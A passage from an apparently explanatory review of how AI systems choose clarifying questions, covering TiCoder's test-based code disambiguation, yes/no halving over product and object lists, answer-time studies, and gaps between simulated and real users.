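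Angluin and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know". If a person can't classify an input, it doesn't matter how the finished system classifies it, so neither label counts as an error. The researchers also assume that people would give the same answer if asked again, so repeating a question doesn't help. They prove that learning remains feasible under these conditions for some classes of logical formulas, with a running time that grows only moderately with the number and length of the inputs people can't judge.

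### Choosing from real inputs

Another solution is to choose questions from a pool of real inputs, such as digits people have written. A real digit may still be ambiguous, but it won't be an average of two others.

A large pool of unlabeled inputs preserves most of the saving in user effort, because the user only has to label the inputs the system asks about. If the system has 2,046 recorded temperatures without labels, it can sort them and find the two on either side of the threshold with about 11 questions. With only 30 recorded temperatures, five questions are enough, but the remaining gap is 2 degrees wide on average. Five questions about invented temperatures would have narrowed it to 1 degree.

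The pool also limits which features a system can separate. If every address with a plus sign in the pool also has a subdomain, no label can show which of the two a user objects to. A system that generates its own inputs can ask about ann+news@example.com, which has a plus sign but no subdomain. For some tasks, such as a function nobody has written yet, there may be no pool at all.

In return, a pool shows which inputs are common. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples a learner needs if it has to guarantee good predictions however the inputs are distributed. The heating example does better because it assumes that temperatures are spread evenly. Ten invented questions leave a gap of 1/32 of a degree. If the room's temperature falls within that gap on most evenings, the system will still be guessing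 on those evenings, and only a record of real temperatures could reveal this.

### Tests that candidate programs disagree on

Invented inputs are more promising for short programs, because a borderline input can still be easy to read. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, take an example from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The exercise is to write a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The wording leaves it unclear whether aa_bb_cc should count, but the string itself is easy to read.

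Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder, which asks users about such cases. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each a generated example that pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and shows the user a test on which the programs disagree. The user answers yes, no or undefined to whether the proposed output is correct.

If the user answers yes, TiCoder drops all programs that don't give the proposed output, and if the user answers no, it drops all programs that do. "Undefined" is for cases such as the square root of −4 in a function that only handles positive numbers, and it doesn't remove any programs. At the end, the user gets a ranked list of the remaining programs and the approved tests, which they can use later to check whether a change has broken the program.

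Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, score each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all programs agree. Programs that crash on the test don't count, so a test that crashes 98 of 100 programs and separates the other two gets the highest possible score.

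A test can be useful to show the user even if its proposed output is wrong. In an example from Fakhoury and colleagues, the model writes three programs and three tests, and two of the tests are wrong. The correct program passes only one test, while the faulty programs pass two and three, so ranking the programs by the number of tests they pass would put the correct one last. But both faulty programs pass the same wrong test, so if the user rejects that test, only the correct program remains.

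### Four programs and two tests

*Intent Formalization* (2026), a later paper that describes TiCoder, gives the example request "Find the shared elements from two lists." A model could interpret this in at least four ways, which give the following outputs for two pairs of lists.

| Program | What it returns | [3, 1, 1] and [1, 3] | [3, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each shared element once, in the order of the first list | [3, 1] | [3, 1] |
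| B | Each shared element once, sorted | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| C | Each shared element as often as both lists contain it | [3, 1] | [3, 1, 1] |
| D | Everything in the first list that also occurs in the second | [3, 1, 1] | [3, 1, 1, 1] |

Suppose there are two tests, one for each pair of lists, and both propose the output [3, 1]. Programs A and C pass the first test and B and D fail it, so its score is 1. Only A passes the second test, so its score is one third. If all four programs are equally likely to be what the user wants, the user's answer gives 1 bit of information for the first test and an expected 0.81 bits for the second. TiCoder shows the user the first test, which has the higher score.

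If the user approves the first test, A and C remain, and the second test distinguishes them. If the user rejects it, B and D remain. The user may have wanted a sorted list or may have missed the second 1, and the rejection doesn't show which. B and D both fail the second test, so TiCoder would need a third test to distinguish them.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tried a version in which a user who rejects a test supplies the correct output. In this version, the second pair of lists is the better question because all four programs give different outputs for it. A single answer therefore yields 2 bits and identifies the right program, while the first pair yields only 1.5 bits. So the best input to ask about depends on what kind of answer the user can give. But TiCoder ranks tests the same way in both versions, so it would still start with the first pair.

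All four programs may be wrong. Suppose the user wants a sorted list that contains each element as often as both lists contain it. This user would reject both tests, but programs B and D would remain, and TiCoder would offer one of them with no sign that it was wrong. If the user instead typed the correct output for the second test, [1, 1, 3], no program would match it, which would show that the system needed new candidates.

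### How people answered

Supplying an output gives the system more information but is harder for the user. Fakhoury and colleagues studied both versions with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. (*Intent Formalization* describes them all as professional developers.) Each participant did three short Python exercises, each with a different assistant. In each exercise, they tried to find the correct program among five, four of which were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, or to say that none was correct.

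One assistant displayed the five programs without asking any questions. The second first asked the participant to approve or reject two tests, and the third showed the same two inputs and asked for the outputs. Both then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers, which left three or four if the answers were right.

| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 40% | 84% | 64% |
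| Seconds per exercise | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Participants got significantly more correct results when they approved or rejected tests than when they saw no tests, but not when they supplied outputs. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced cognitive load. The two versions did not differ significantly in correct results, and none of the differences in time was significant. With about five people per combination of exercise and assistant, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

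In one exercise, the task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. One test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6, for which the correct answer is 0. All the participants who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it. Of those who had to supply the answer, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. The proposed answer probably reminded people to start from 0. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might not have noticed the mistake if the proposed answer had been 3, so asking for approval may have worked well in this exercise because the proposal happened to be right.

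In another exercise, though, every participant rejected both proposed outputs, which were wrong. In one of these tests, the proposed output was that "Hello_world" consists of lowercase letters, an easy mistake to spot. The study has no test with a wrong output as tempting as 3 was in the exercise on missing numbers, so it can't show how often people would approve such an output.

In the remaining exercise, everyone answered the tests correctly with both versions. Two participants who had supplied outputs still chose a wrong program, while nobody who had approved or rejected tests did. Those two participants made their errors when reading the programs, so the errors are weak evidence about which question is easier to answer.

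The tests also helped people understand the exercise. Participants who saw no tests had difficulty explaining what confused them about phrases such as "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they came up with their own example, while those who saw tests could point to one of the tests.

The study measured how well people interpret somebody else's description. Participants had no function of their own in mind, and the benchmark determined which answers were right. A participant who answered 3 had therefore misread the exercise, although a user who wanted a function that returns 3 would have been right to give that answer and might have done so without hesitation.

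TiCoder keeps only programs that agree with every answer, so a wrong yes or no always removes the correct program. If people are right nine times out of ten and their errors are independent, all five answers in a session will be right only 59% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip tests they are unsure about. A system could also give less weight to programs that conflict with an answer instead of deleting them, as OPEN does with its personas.

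### Accuracy gained per answer

Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder on hundreds of exercises, using each exercise's reference solution in place of a user, so every answer was correct. They used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One answer raised the share of exercises solved by 22.5 percentage points on MBPP and by 24.8 points on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. After five answers, the gains were 37.7 and 54.0 points.

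Fakhoury and colleagues repeated this with seven models, the newest of which were versions of GPT-4. Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per exercise. The following figures are the percentages of MBPP exercises that four of the models solved.

| Model | No questions | Approve or reject: 1 answer | 5 answers | Supply output: 1 answer | 5 answers | At least one of 100 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
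| GPT-4-32k | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| code-davinci-002 | 48.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9 | 28.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

The first answer helps most. For code-davinci-002, five successive approvals or rejections add 20.2, 7.8, 3.2, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Averaged over all seven models and both benchmarks, one approval or rejection adds 15.1 points and five add 26.3. Supplying outputs adds 21.1 points after one answer and 33.5 after five. (The paper puts this last average at about 46 points, which does not match its results for the individual models.)

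Some of the first gain may not come from the user's answer. The no-question figure is the chance that a randomly chosen program is correct, whereas after an answer TiCoder picks the program that passes the most generated tests. That ranking might help even without an answer, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the answer's.

The last column is an upper limit, because TiCoder can only choose among the programs it already has. GPT-4-32k wrote no correct program for about one in eight exercises. After five outputs, its score was within 2 points of the limit, so more questions could hardly have helped, though more varied candidate programs might have.

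Running the programs to check them against the user's answer also works better than adding the answer to a language model's prompt. GPT-4-32k solved 78.3% of the MBPP exercises with one of the benchmark's own tests in its prompt, and 80.9% with all of them. TiCoder reached 81.6% after one approval or rejection. On HumanEval, the figures were 65.3%, 70.4% and 76.1%. A model that reads a test may still write a program that fails it, whereas TiCoder removes such programs. However, the comparison favours TiCoder because it chose from 100 programs, while the model prompted with tests had only one attempt.

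### Sampling new candidates after each answer

Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, active task disambiguation, chooses questions on the same principle. The system samples a set of solutions and up to five possible questions. It works out the answer each solution implies for each question, then asks the question with the highest entropy over these answers. For tests with two outcomes and no crashes, this gives the same ranking as TiCoder's score. Entropy also works for questions with many possible answers, so in the example with lists, the second pair would correctly score higher when the user supplies the output.

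After each answer, the system samples new solutions and keeps only those that pass all the tests so far, so it can find a program that was missing from the first set. TiCoder can't, because it never adds to its original 100 programs.

Tests of the method used 48 exercises from HumanEval and from APPS, which contains harder problems from programming competitions. They excluded exercises that the models already solved nearly every time. The four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, date from 2023 and 2024. Reference solutions again answered in place of users, with four questions per exercise. Choosing the most informative of five questions led to more accurate programs than using a question the model had written directly. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, so it may be smaller still for current ones.

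As with TiCoder, asking for an output led to more accurate programs than asking for approval of a proposed one. This is unsurprising because the reference solutions make no mistakes, and a correct output always shows whether a proposed output for the same input is right, so it provides at least as much information. Kobalczyk and colleagues expect that supplying outputs would take people more mental effort, and only experiments with people can show how much of the extra information would be lost to their errors.

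More accurate programs don't prove that the system has learned what the user wants. GPT-4o-mini solved only about 35% of the APPS problems at the start, and it may have failed many of the others because they were difficult rather than because their descriptions were ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a correct input and output can help a model write better code even when the description was already clear.

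In a second experiment, the models played a ten-question version of Twenty Questions in which they had to guess one of 15 animals. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. Before each question, the guessing model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, and the system chose the question that split the list most evenly. This worked better than having the model write a question directly or pick the best of five questions it had written.

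The system treated all 20 animals as equally likely. When it weighted them by the model's probabilities instead, the results were considerably worse, because the model often gave the highest probabilities to the wrong animals. The same could happen with a user with unusual preferences.

The variety of the list also affected the information score. With ten animals, asking the model for a "diverse, and representative" set raised the average score of 330 questions from 0.46 to 0.57. With 30 animals, the average rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, presumably because a longer list is more varied anyway.

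Even a varied sample of candidates can miss a user's unusual preference. If all the candidates treat a case the same way, the system won't ask about it. All four programs for shared elements would treat "Ann" and "ann" as different names, so a user who wants to ignore capitalization will never see a test about it. That user can approve every test that does appear and still get the wrong program.

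## Yes/no questions when the candidates can be listed

Halving a range of temperatures works because the range includes every possible threshold. Similarly, with a complete list of the products in a shop or the cabinets in a house, the system can work out in advance which items each answer would rule out, and use that to choose its yes/no questions.

### Halving a list of products

In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at choosing its own yes/no questions. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) gave it six phone cases. Five were plastic and one was leather, five fitted an iPhone and one an Android phone, and the colours were green, red, blue and purple. GPT-4 asked in turn whether the case was plastic, for an iPhone, blue, green or red, and after five answers it concluded that the user wanted the purple one.

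Each of these questions separated a single case from the rest, so GPT-4 did no better than if it had asked about the cases one at a time, which takes 3.3 questions on average and five at worst. Asking "Is it green?" first would split the six cases into two and four, and "Is it red?" would then split the four evenly. This takes 2.7 questions on average and at most three, and no other sequence of yes/no questions has a lower average. In general, finding one of n equally likely items takes at least log₂ n yes/no answers on average, which is about 3.3 for ten items and 10 for a thousand.

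Piriyakulkij and colleagues had GPT-4 propose several questions and predict, for each product, how someone who wanted it would answer. Their program asked the question whose predicted answers divided the remaining products most evenly, then removed the products that didn't fit the reply. They tested it on 150 lists of ten similar products, each with one product chosen at random as the target. The program found the target more often after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing.

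The advantage appeared only from the second question onwards. If the first question separates k products from the other 10 − k, and the system then guesses among those that remain, it is right 20% of the time, whatever k is. An even split helps later because it leaves both groups large enough for further questions to divide. Well-chosen questions can raise the success rate to 40% after two answers, 80% after three and 100% after four.

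GPT-4 also played the user in this experiment, with the same prompt the program used to predict answers. The program could therefore predict exactly how each possible user would reply, and a truthful answer could never remove the target. If a question was about a feature the product description didn't mention, the simulated user had to answer "no", whereas a real customer might not know or care.

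### Halving with people who make mistakes

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tried halving with real people. Participants read the description of an Amazon product, which then disappeared from the screen. They answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about whether a term was relevant to the product. The system always asked the question that came closest to splitting the probability in half, and it showed pictures of the 16 most likely products after each answer.

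With one group of 53 people, the system used the correct answers even when participants made mistakes, and they answered an average of 11.4 questions per product. With another group of 48, it used the answers people gave, and the average was 21. About 12% of this group's answers were wrong and another 10% were "not sure". At those rates, a question that splits the list in half yields about 0.39 bits of information instead of 1. The second group also gave up more often, with 38% stopping because they had found the product, compared with 77% of the first group.

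Users answered a few questions wrongly almost every time. A system that chooses questions only by how evenly they split the list won't screen these out. Error rates also differ a lot between systems, at 1.5% of answers in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) and 12% in *Learning to Ask* (2024). All three studies counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the product's description, so some of the errors may be in the descriptions.

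### A robot looking for one cabinet

ProCompNav, a simulated robot by Kwon and colleagues, looks for one of several similar objects. It has to list the candidates itself before it can ask about them. After the request "Find the cabinet", it proceeds as follows.

1. It explores until it has found five different cabinets, or until it has used 400 of its 500 steps. It takes pictures of each cabinet from several sides, and a model that can read images describes them.
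2. It picks two very similar cabinets, and a language model lists properties that they share, including objects nearby.
3. Another model scores how well each cabinet's description supports each property. The robot chooses the property that best separates the pair from the rest. Any other cabinet that clearly has this property joins the pair.
4. It asks whether the user's cabinet has the property, discards the group that doesn't fit the answer, and repeats the comparison until one cabinet remains.

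In an example with dressers, the answer to "Is there a red box nearby?" rules out three of them at once, and the answer to "Is there a TV on top?" identifies the right one.

With five equally likely candidates, splitting off a pair each time takes 2.4 questions on average, the fewest possible. The robot averaged 2.2, partly because it sometimes found fewer than five candidates. Splitting off pairs would be a poor choice for longer lists. With 16 candidates, it would take 5.4 questions on average, while halving the list each time would take 4.

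The older system AIUTA, from *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024), judges each object as the robot comes across it. A language model scores how well the object matches what the user has said so far. The robot stops if the score is high, moves on if it is low, and asks an open question if it is in between. Kwon and colleagues reran AIUTA with the model they used for ProCompNav, and added several versions that first collect the same list as ProCompNav. The results below are for 831 searches in "Val Seen", the test set with familiar kinds of object.

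| Method | Questions | Success | Tokens in replies per search | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA: judge each object when found | Open | 10.5% | 109.5 | 1.2 |
| List first, one question per candidate | Open | 17.5% | 460.2 | 4.1 |
| List first, one question per candidate | Yes/no | 17.2% | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| List first, questions written without seeing it | Yes/no | 14.1% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
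| List first, questions written from one candidate at a time | Yes/no | 19.6% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| ProCompNav: list first, compare candidates | Yes/no | 23.7% | 4.2 | 2.2 |

ProCompNav succeeded more than twice as often as AIUTA, but the difference can't be attributed to question format alone, because the two systems also use candidates differently. Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of format. Switching from open to yes/no questions left success almost unchanged (17.5% and 17.2%, a difference well within chance) and cut the replies from 460 tokens to 7.5. The higher success rate came from listing the candidates before deciding, and then from comparing them to choose the question.

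Yes/no questions did worse than open ones when the model wrote them without looking at the list. In 56% of these searches the robot used up its limit of four questions, compared with 2% for ProCompNav. (The methods with one question per candidate had no limit.)

A long reply doesn't help much if it describes what the candidates have in common. In one search for a cabinet, a robot asked five open questions, mostly about the wood finish and the colour of the wall, received five paragraphs in reply, and chose the wrong cabinet. ProCompNav found the right one after asking whether it was light brown and whether it had an arched mirror on top. Facts supplied in advance had the same weakness. ProCompNav's success rate stayed at about 22% when the first request included up to three true statements about the object.

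Kwon and colleagues did not test open questions chosen by comparing the candidates. For example, if five cabinets each had a different thing on top, a single answer to "What is on top of it?" would identify the one the user meant.

### Seconds per answer

Kwon and colleagues measured how long 20 people took to answer questions taken from the robots' logs. Participants saw a picture of the target object throughout. They pressed a button to answer yes/no questions, with "don't know" as a third option, and typed their answers to open questions. The median time from the appearance of a question to the answer was 2.69 seconds for yes/no questions and 9.25 seconds for open ones.

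An open answer therefore has to provide 9.25 / 2.69 = 3.4 times as much information as a yes/no answer to break even on time. If the yes/no question splits the list in half and the user answers correctly, that means 3.4 bits. Identifying one of five equally likely candidates takes only 2.3 bits, so no open answer can provide enough. Even an open answer that identified the object would take 9.25 seconds, compared with about 6.5 seconds for the 2.4 yes/no questions needed on average. The open question becomes faster at about 11 candidates, provided that one answer identifies the right one. If one in ten yes/no answers is wrong, an open answer needs only 1.8 bits to break even.

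The ratio also depends on what else the user is doing. In a second study, participants could do other work while they waited for the robot, and the median yes/no answer took 5.28 seconds when the questions came together and 6.27 seconds when they came at intervals. If an interruption delays open answers by the same few seconds, the ratio falls to a little over 2, and the break-even list shrinks to four or five candidates. Of the 20 participants, 14 preferred to receive the questions together, though a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine if participants had no preference. To ask the questions together, the robot must make its list first.

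In the first study, all 20 participants preferred the yes/no questions overall, and they preferred them in 96 of 100 comparisons. But each person answered 13 yes/no questions and 27 open ones, because Kwon and colleagues kept each robot's original series of questions. Some of the preference may be for answering about half as many questions. The difference in number affects the times per question less, though some open questions covered two things at once and took longer to read. The participants were unpaid volunteers in their twenties and thirties, recruited among colleagues and acquaintances. They typed their answers, and speaking to a robot might take less time.

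### Simulated users write more than people

Of the participants' 540 open answers, which were in Korean, 481 (89.1%) had at most three words, and the median was one word. The simulated user in the benchmark wrote about 112 tokens per open answer. Korean words and tokens are not directly comparable, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in units. When asked about the colour or finish of a cabinet, the simulated user wrote a paragraph on the sheen, the grain and how light reflected off the drawers. Kwon and colleagues had given it the picture and the question with no instruction about length, so a different prompt might have produced shorter answers.

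The benchmark exaggerates how much work it takes to answer open questions. Per question, the simulated replies to open questions were about 60 times as long as the yes/no answers, but real people took 3.4 times as long to answer an open question as a yes/no question.

Wordy simulated users may also make open questions look more successful than they would be with people. When the robot asked about the cabinet's finish, the simulated user also mentioned the mirror on top, which someone who just types "brown" would not do. But the extra detail isn't always reliable. In reply to four questions about a picture frame near a desk, the simulated user described it as black, white, dark and then white again.

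The same problem affects a test with wrong answers. When Kwon and colleagues gave each answer a 20% chance of being wrong, ProCompNav's success fell from 23.7% to 17.1%, while the version with one open question per candidate fell only from 17.5% to 16.9%. A wrong yes or no contains no correct information, and the robot discards the whole group that contains the target. In the open answers, they changed only the detail the robot had asked about, so the rest of the paragraph was still correct.

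Taioli and colleagues compared real and simulated users of AIUTA, and the robot succeeded in 42.5% of searches with each. This is some evidence that wordiness matters little for success, but with only 20 people and 40 searches, the comparison could have missed a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points.

A larger comparison found that simulated users make tasks easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same customer-service requests to the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages.

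Better prompts can make simulated users more realistic. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) also found that simulated users wrote too much, in this case while being tutored in mathematics or creating documents. When they added profiles of real users' knowledge and writing style to the prompts, the correlation between assistants' ratings with simulated users and with real ones rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in the mathematics task. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings, some habits became more human, but the overall resemblance to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Simulated users aren't always wordier than real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), both wrote similar numbers of words per message, though the simulated users were still about twice as likely to use polite phrases.

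Simulated users probably distort comparisons between open and yes/no questions more than comparisons between two sets of yes/no questions, because they can't add anything to a yes/no answer.

### Wishes that are not on the list

Piriyakulkij and colleagues always include the target in the list of candidates, whereas ProCompNav has to find it first. ProCompNav failed in 634 of the 831 searches, and in 436 of those failures the target was not among the candidates. When the target was among the candidates, the robot picked it about two times in three, compared with the one in five expected from guessing among five. Waiting for six candidates instead of five raised the success rate by 1.8 percentage points but made the search longer.

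As with TiCoder's candidate programs, halving doesn't reveal when the target is missing from the list, because every answer leaves at least one candidate. Someone who wants a yellow phone case, which isn't among the six, would truthfully say that it is neither green nor red. If they also said that it wasn't blue, the system would offer them the purple one.

ProCompNav has a partial safeguard. If no property splits the remaining candidates, it asks about one they all share, and goes back to exploring if the user answers "no". AIUTA can reject every object it finds because it compares each one with the user's description instead of with the other candidates, but it often accepted a wrong object early on.

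Expected information gain doesn't account for an incomplete list unless the calculation includes that possibility. Suppose one user in ten wants something that isn't on a list of eight products, and that such users are equally likely to answer yes or no to each question. After three halving questions, one product remains, and the probability that the user wants something else is still 10%. The question "Is it this one?" then has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. A system that treats its list as complete would calculate a gain of zero and never ask, although the user could answer in a few seconds.

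## What users can answer, and what being asked does to them

Even when a question takes only a few seconds to answer, the user may have to think hard, may resent the interruption, or may trust the result too much because the system asked first. Calling all of these "effort" can obscure how they differ, and a system that reduces one of these problems may make another worse.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examines which questions users can answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports on an assistant trained to question people who may stop answering. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how people responded to different ways of being asked. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how an assistant's questions affect the way people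 check its recommendations.

| Study | Time | Mental demand | Annoyance | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Number of questions only | – | – | – |
| M R and colleagues | Length of the whole round | – | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | – | – | Ratings from glad to annoyed | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Time spent on the recommendation, but not on the questions | Ratings | – | Acceptance of recommendations that break a requirement |

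### What someone who reports a bug can answer

When people find a bug in a software project, they describe it in an issue, and a developer or an AI agent tries to fix it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 112 issues that experts had rated as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5, a model from 2025, then rewrote 500 issues, leaving out some of these categories. A coding agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open model from the same year, succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewritten versions, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

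They estimated each category's contribution by training statistical models to predict success from the categories present, then calculating Shapley values. These divide a prediction among its inputs according to how much it changes, on average, when each input is added to the others. The table shows each category's share of the total and what two models asked about when they could ask questions. CLARITI is a model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask questions.

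| Missing information | Example | Share of total importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
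| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | Documentation behind a link | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Error information probably helps most because an error message often gives the file and line where the program failed, so the agent can start looking there. But the ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5 could also describe errors and expected behaviour vaguely instead of removing them, if removing them would have made the issue sound unnatural, so the figures for these two categories may be too low.

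The measure also depends on how often a category was missing. In a simple additive model, if a category raises the chance of success by β and is present in a share p of the issues, its average absolute Shapley value is 2p(1 − p)β. A category missing from half the issues would score 0.5β and one missing from a tenth would score 0.18β, even if answers about the two were equally helpful. A system deciding what to ask about a particular issue needs β rather than this average.

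GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote questions about 500 of the rewritten issues. GPT-5 judged a question answerable if the requested information was in the original issue but missing from the rewritten one. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy or observe, such as an exact value, a small example, or the result of an action the user could carry out. "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" is not, because working that out is the developer's job.

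Very general and very technical questions fail for opposite reasons. Anyone can respond to "Can you provide more details?", but the question doesn't indicate which details the developer needs, and the user has already written down what seemed relevant. A question about the internal state of a cache manager is precise, but the user who ran into the bug usually can't see that state. A system that calculates expected information gain without allowing for "I don't know" will overrate the technical question.

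The study doesn't test how general questions work in practice, because GPT-5 had instructions to count them as unanswerable whatever the issue contained. The original issue also leaves out things users know or could look up. People often know their Python version without mentioning it, for example, but GPT-5 would have counted a question about it as unanswerable if the version wasn't in the issue. By this measure, only 37% of GPT-5's own questions were answerable in the final test, which may be too low for real users.

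That test compared GPT-5 with CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters. Training rewarded CLARITI for questions that were answerable, specific to the issue, about important categories, and not already answered in the text. On 250 issues, with GPT-5 as the simulated user, the agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without questions, 35.6% after an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% after an average of 3.0 from CLARITI. Given the full issue, the agent succeeded 41.6% of the time. CLARITI's questions led to success on only three more issues than GPT-5's, so its main benefit was needing fewer questions.

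When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerability, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. But GPT-5 nano's questions were just as rarely answerable (34%), and the agent succeeded 29.6% of the time with them, so the reward must have affected something else too.

A question can be answerable and still take a lot of work to answer. To answer a single question that GPT-5 nano generated about a bug that put stray spaces into a PDF, the user would have to describe the full build process, including the commands, the Makefile and any custom scripts. A simulated user can look this up in the original issue at once, while a person might need several minutes to collect it. No people took part in this study, so it shows which questions can be answered but not how much effort answering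 them takes.

### Users who stop answering

A real user can also lose patience and stop. M R and colleagues trained an assistant for this situation, using image generation as the task. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into at least 20 details each, hid 1 to 15 of those details, and had a language model write a request from the rest. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asked questions and then wrote a full description for an image generator. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played the user and could see the original description. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

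One version of the simulated user answered every question. The other could stop at any point, with

P(the user gives at most b answers) = (b/B)^1.5

where B is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask. If B is 10, 3% of users stop after the first answer, 35% have stopped by the fifth, and the average is 6.5 answers. For each request, the assistant made 32 attempts and learned from how each one scored relative to the group's average. The simulated user had the same patience in all 32, so no attempt did better just because its user happened to stay longer.

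With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details. Training with patient users raised this to 78.2%, and training with impatient users to 76.4%. The assistant trained with patient users also did slightly better when the test users were impatient (69.1% against 65.9%). M R and colleagues had expected impatience to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. The reward may have prevented this, because it counted every hidden detail equally. If each answer provides one detail, any five answers give the same reward.

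M R and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with patient users on 76 people, in a preregistered experiment with 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. The system then generated one image. Each participant did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, and could not see the description the assistant wrote.

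| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Duration in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity of the text to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Training reduced the burden by some measures but not others. People answered 43% fewer questions, but the conversations contained 37% more words. Rounds took 18% less time, though some of that may be reduced waiting, because the trained assistant generated only about half as many tokens before responding. M R and colleagues did not ask participants how demanding or annoying the questions were, so answering fewer of them may not have taken less mental effort.

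The similarity gains were measured automatically, and the study doesn't show whether participants noticed them. The trained assistant had a clear advantage when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered none or one. Half of all rounds had three answers or fewer, so many people stopped before the better questions could make much difference.

Training also led the assistant to ask fewer yes/no questions and more open questions about a named part of the picture, such as what to include in the background. Participants replied in longer, fuller sentences, whereas those in the study by Kwon and colleagues mostly answered open questions with one word. The image task encouraged long answers because people had the photograph in front of them and expected a bonus for a close match.

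Some of the trained assistant's questions were very broad, such as "What should be included in the scene?", which is not much more specific than "Can you provide more details?" These questions still did well here because the participants had plenty left to describe and could see all of it, so they needed little guidance. Broad questions probably help less when a user has already reported everything they noticed about a bug.

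It isn't clear why people stopped sooner with the trained assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that users stop when they feel they have communicated enough. The longer questions may also have tired them. The reason matters to a designer because stopping early spares satisfied users unnecessary work, but tired users may have left out something important.

### Welcome questions and annoying ones

Kim and colleagues studied users who, like most people who ask for help, don't have a photograph of what they want. These users ask a language model for an interactive page, such as a study guide or a trip planner, and discover some of their preferences only when they see it. The researchers' system, DITTO, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to build the page and adds marks where the user can make a decision. A mark might be a small question mark beside a chart, a set of alternative layouts, an empty slot, or a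 rough sketch that appears before the finished page.

Twelve people each used DITTO for a learning task, a writing task and a planning task. The system showed them 330 marks, and they acted on 42%. Participants rated the origin of 169 of their preferences and said that 63% had emerged from seeing the mark. The study didn't compare DITTO with a system that doesn't ask, so some of these preferences might have emerged from using the page anyway.

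Participants were about as glad to see the marks they ignored as the marks they acted on, giving them average ratings of 3.97 and 3.98 on a scale from 1 (annoyed) to 5 (glad). Some said an unused alternative had confirmed that they preferred the existing design. A system that treats every unanswered question as a failure would therefore remove some questions that people are glad to see.

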